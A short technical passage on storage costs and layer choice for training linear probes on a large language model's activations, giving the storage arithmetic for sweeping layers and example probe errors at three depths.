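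Sweeping more layers takes little extra work, because one pass through the model produces the activations for all of them. In an 80-layer model whose vectors have 8,192 entries of two bytes each, the last-token activations for 10,000 statements take up 164 megabytes per layer, or 13 gigabytes in total. A coarse sweep saves much more storage when the probe reads every token. With 100 tokens per statement, all 80 layers would need 1.3 terabytes, and ten layers would need 164 gigabytes. For probes that average over tokens, it is worth using some of the saved storage to test the second normalisation step as well as the residual stream at each layer.

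If ten layers are too many to probe, probing three is still much better than probing one. Probes at 45%, 60% and 80% of the depth, here layers 36, 48 and 64, would have errors of 0.128, 0.085 and 0.062 on the selection set. These errors are enough to show that the error is still falling at 60% and that the fixed rule picks too early a layer.
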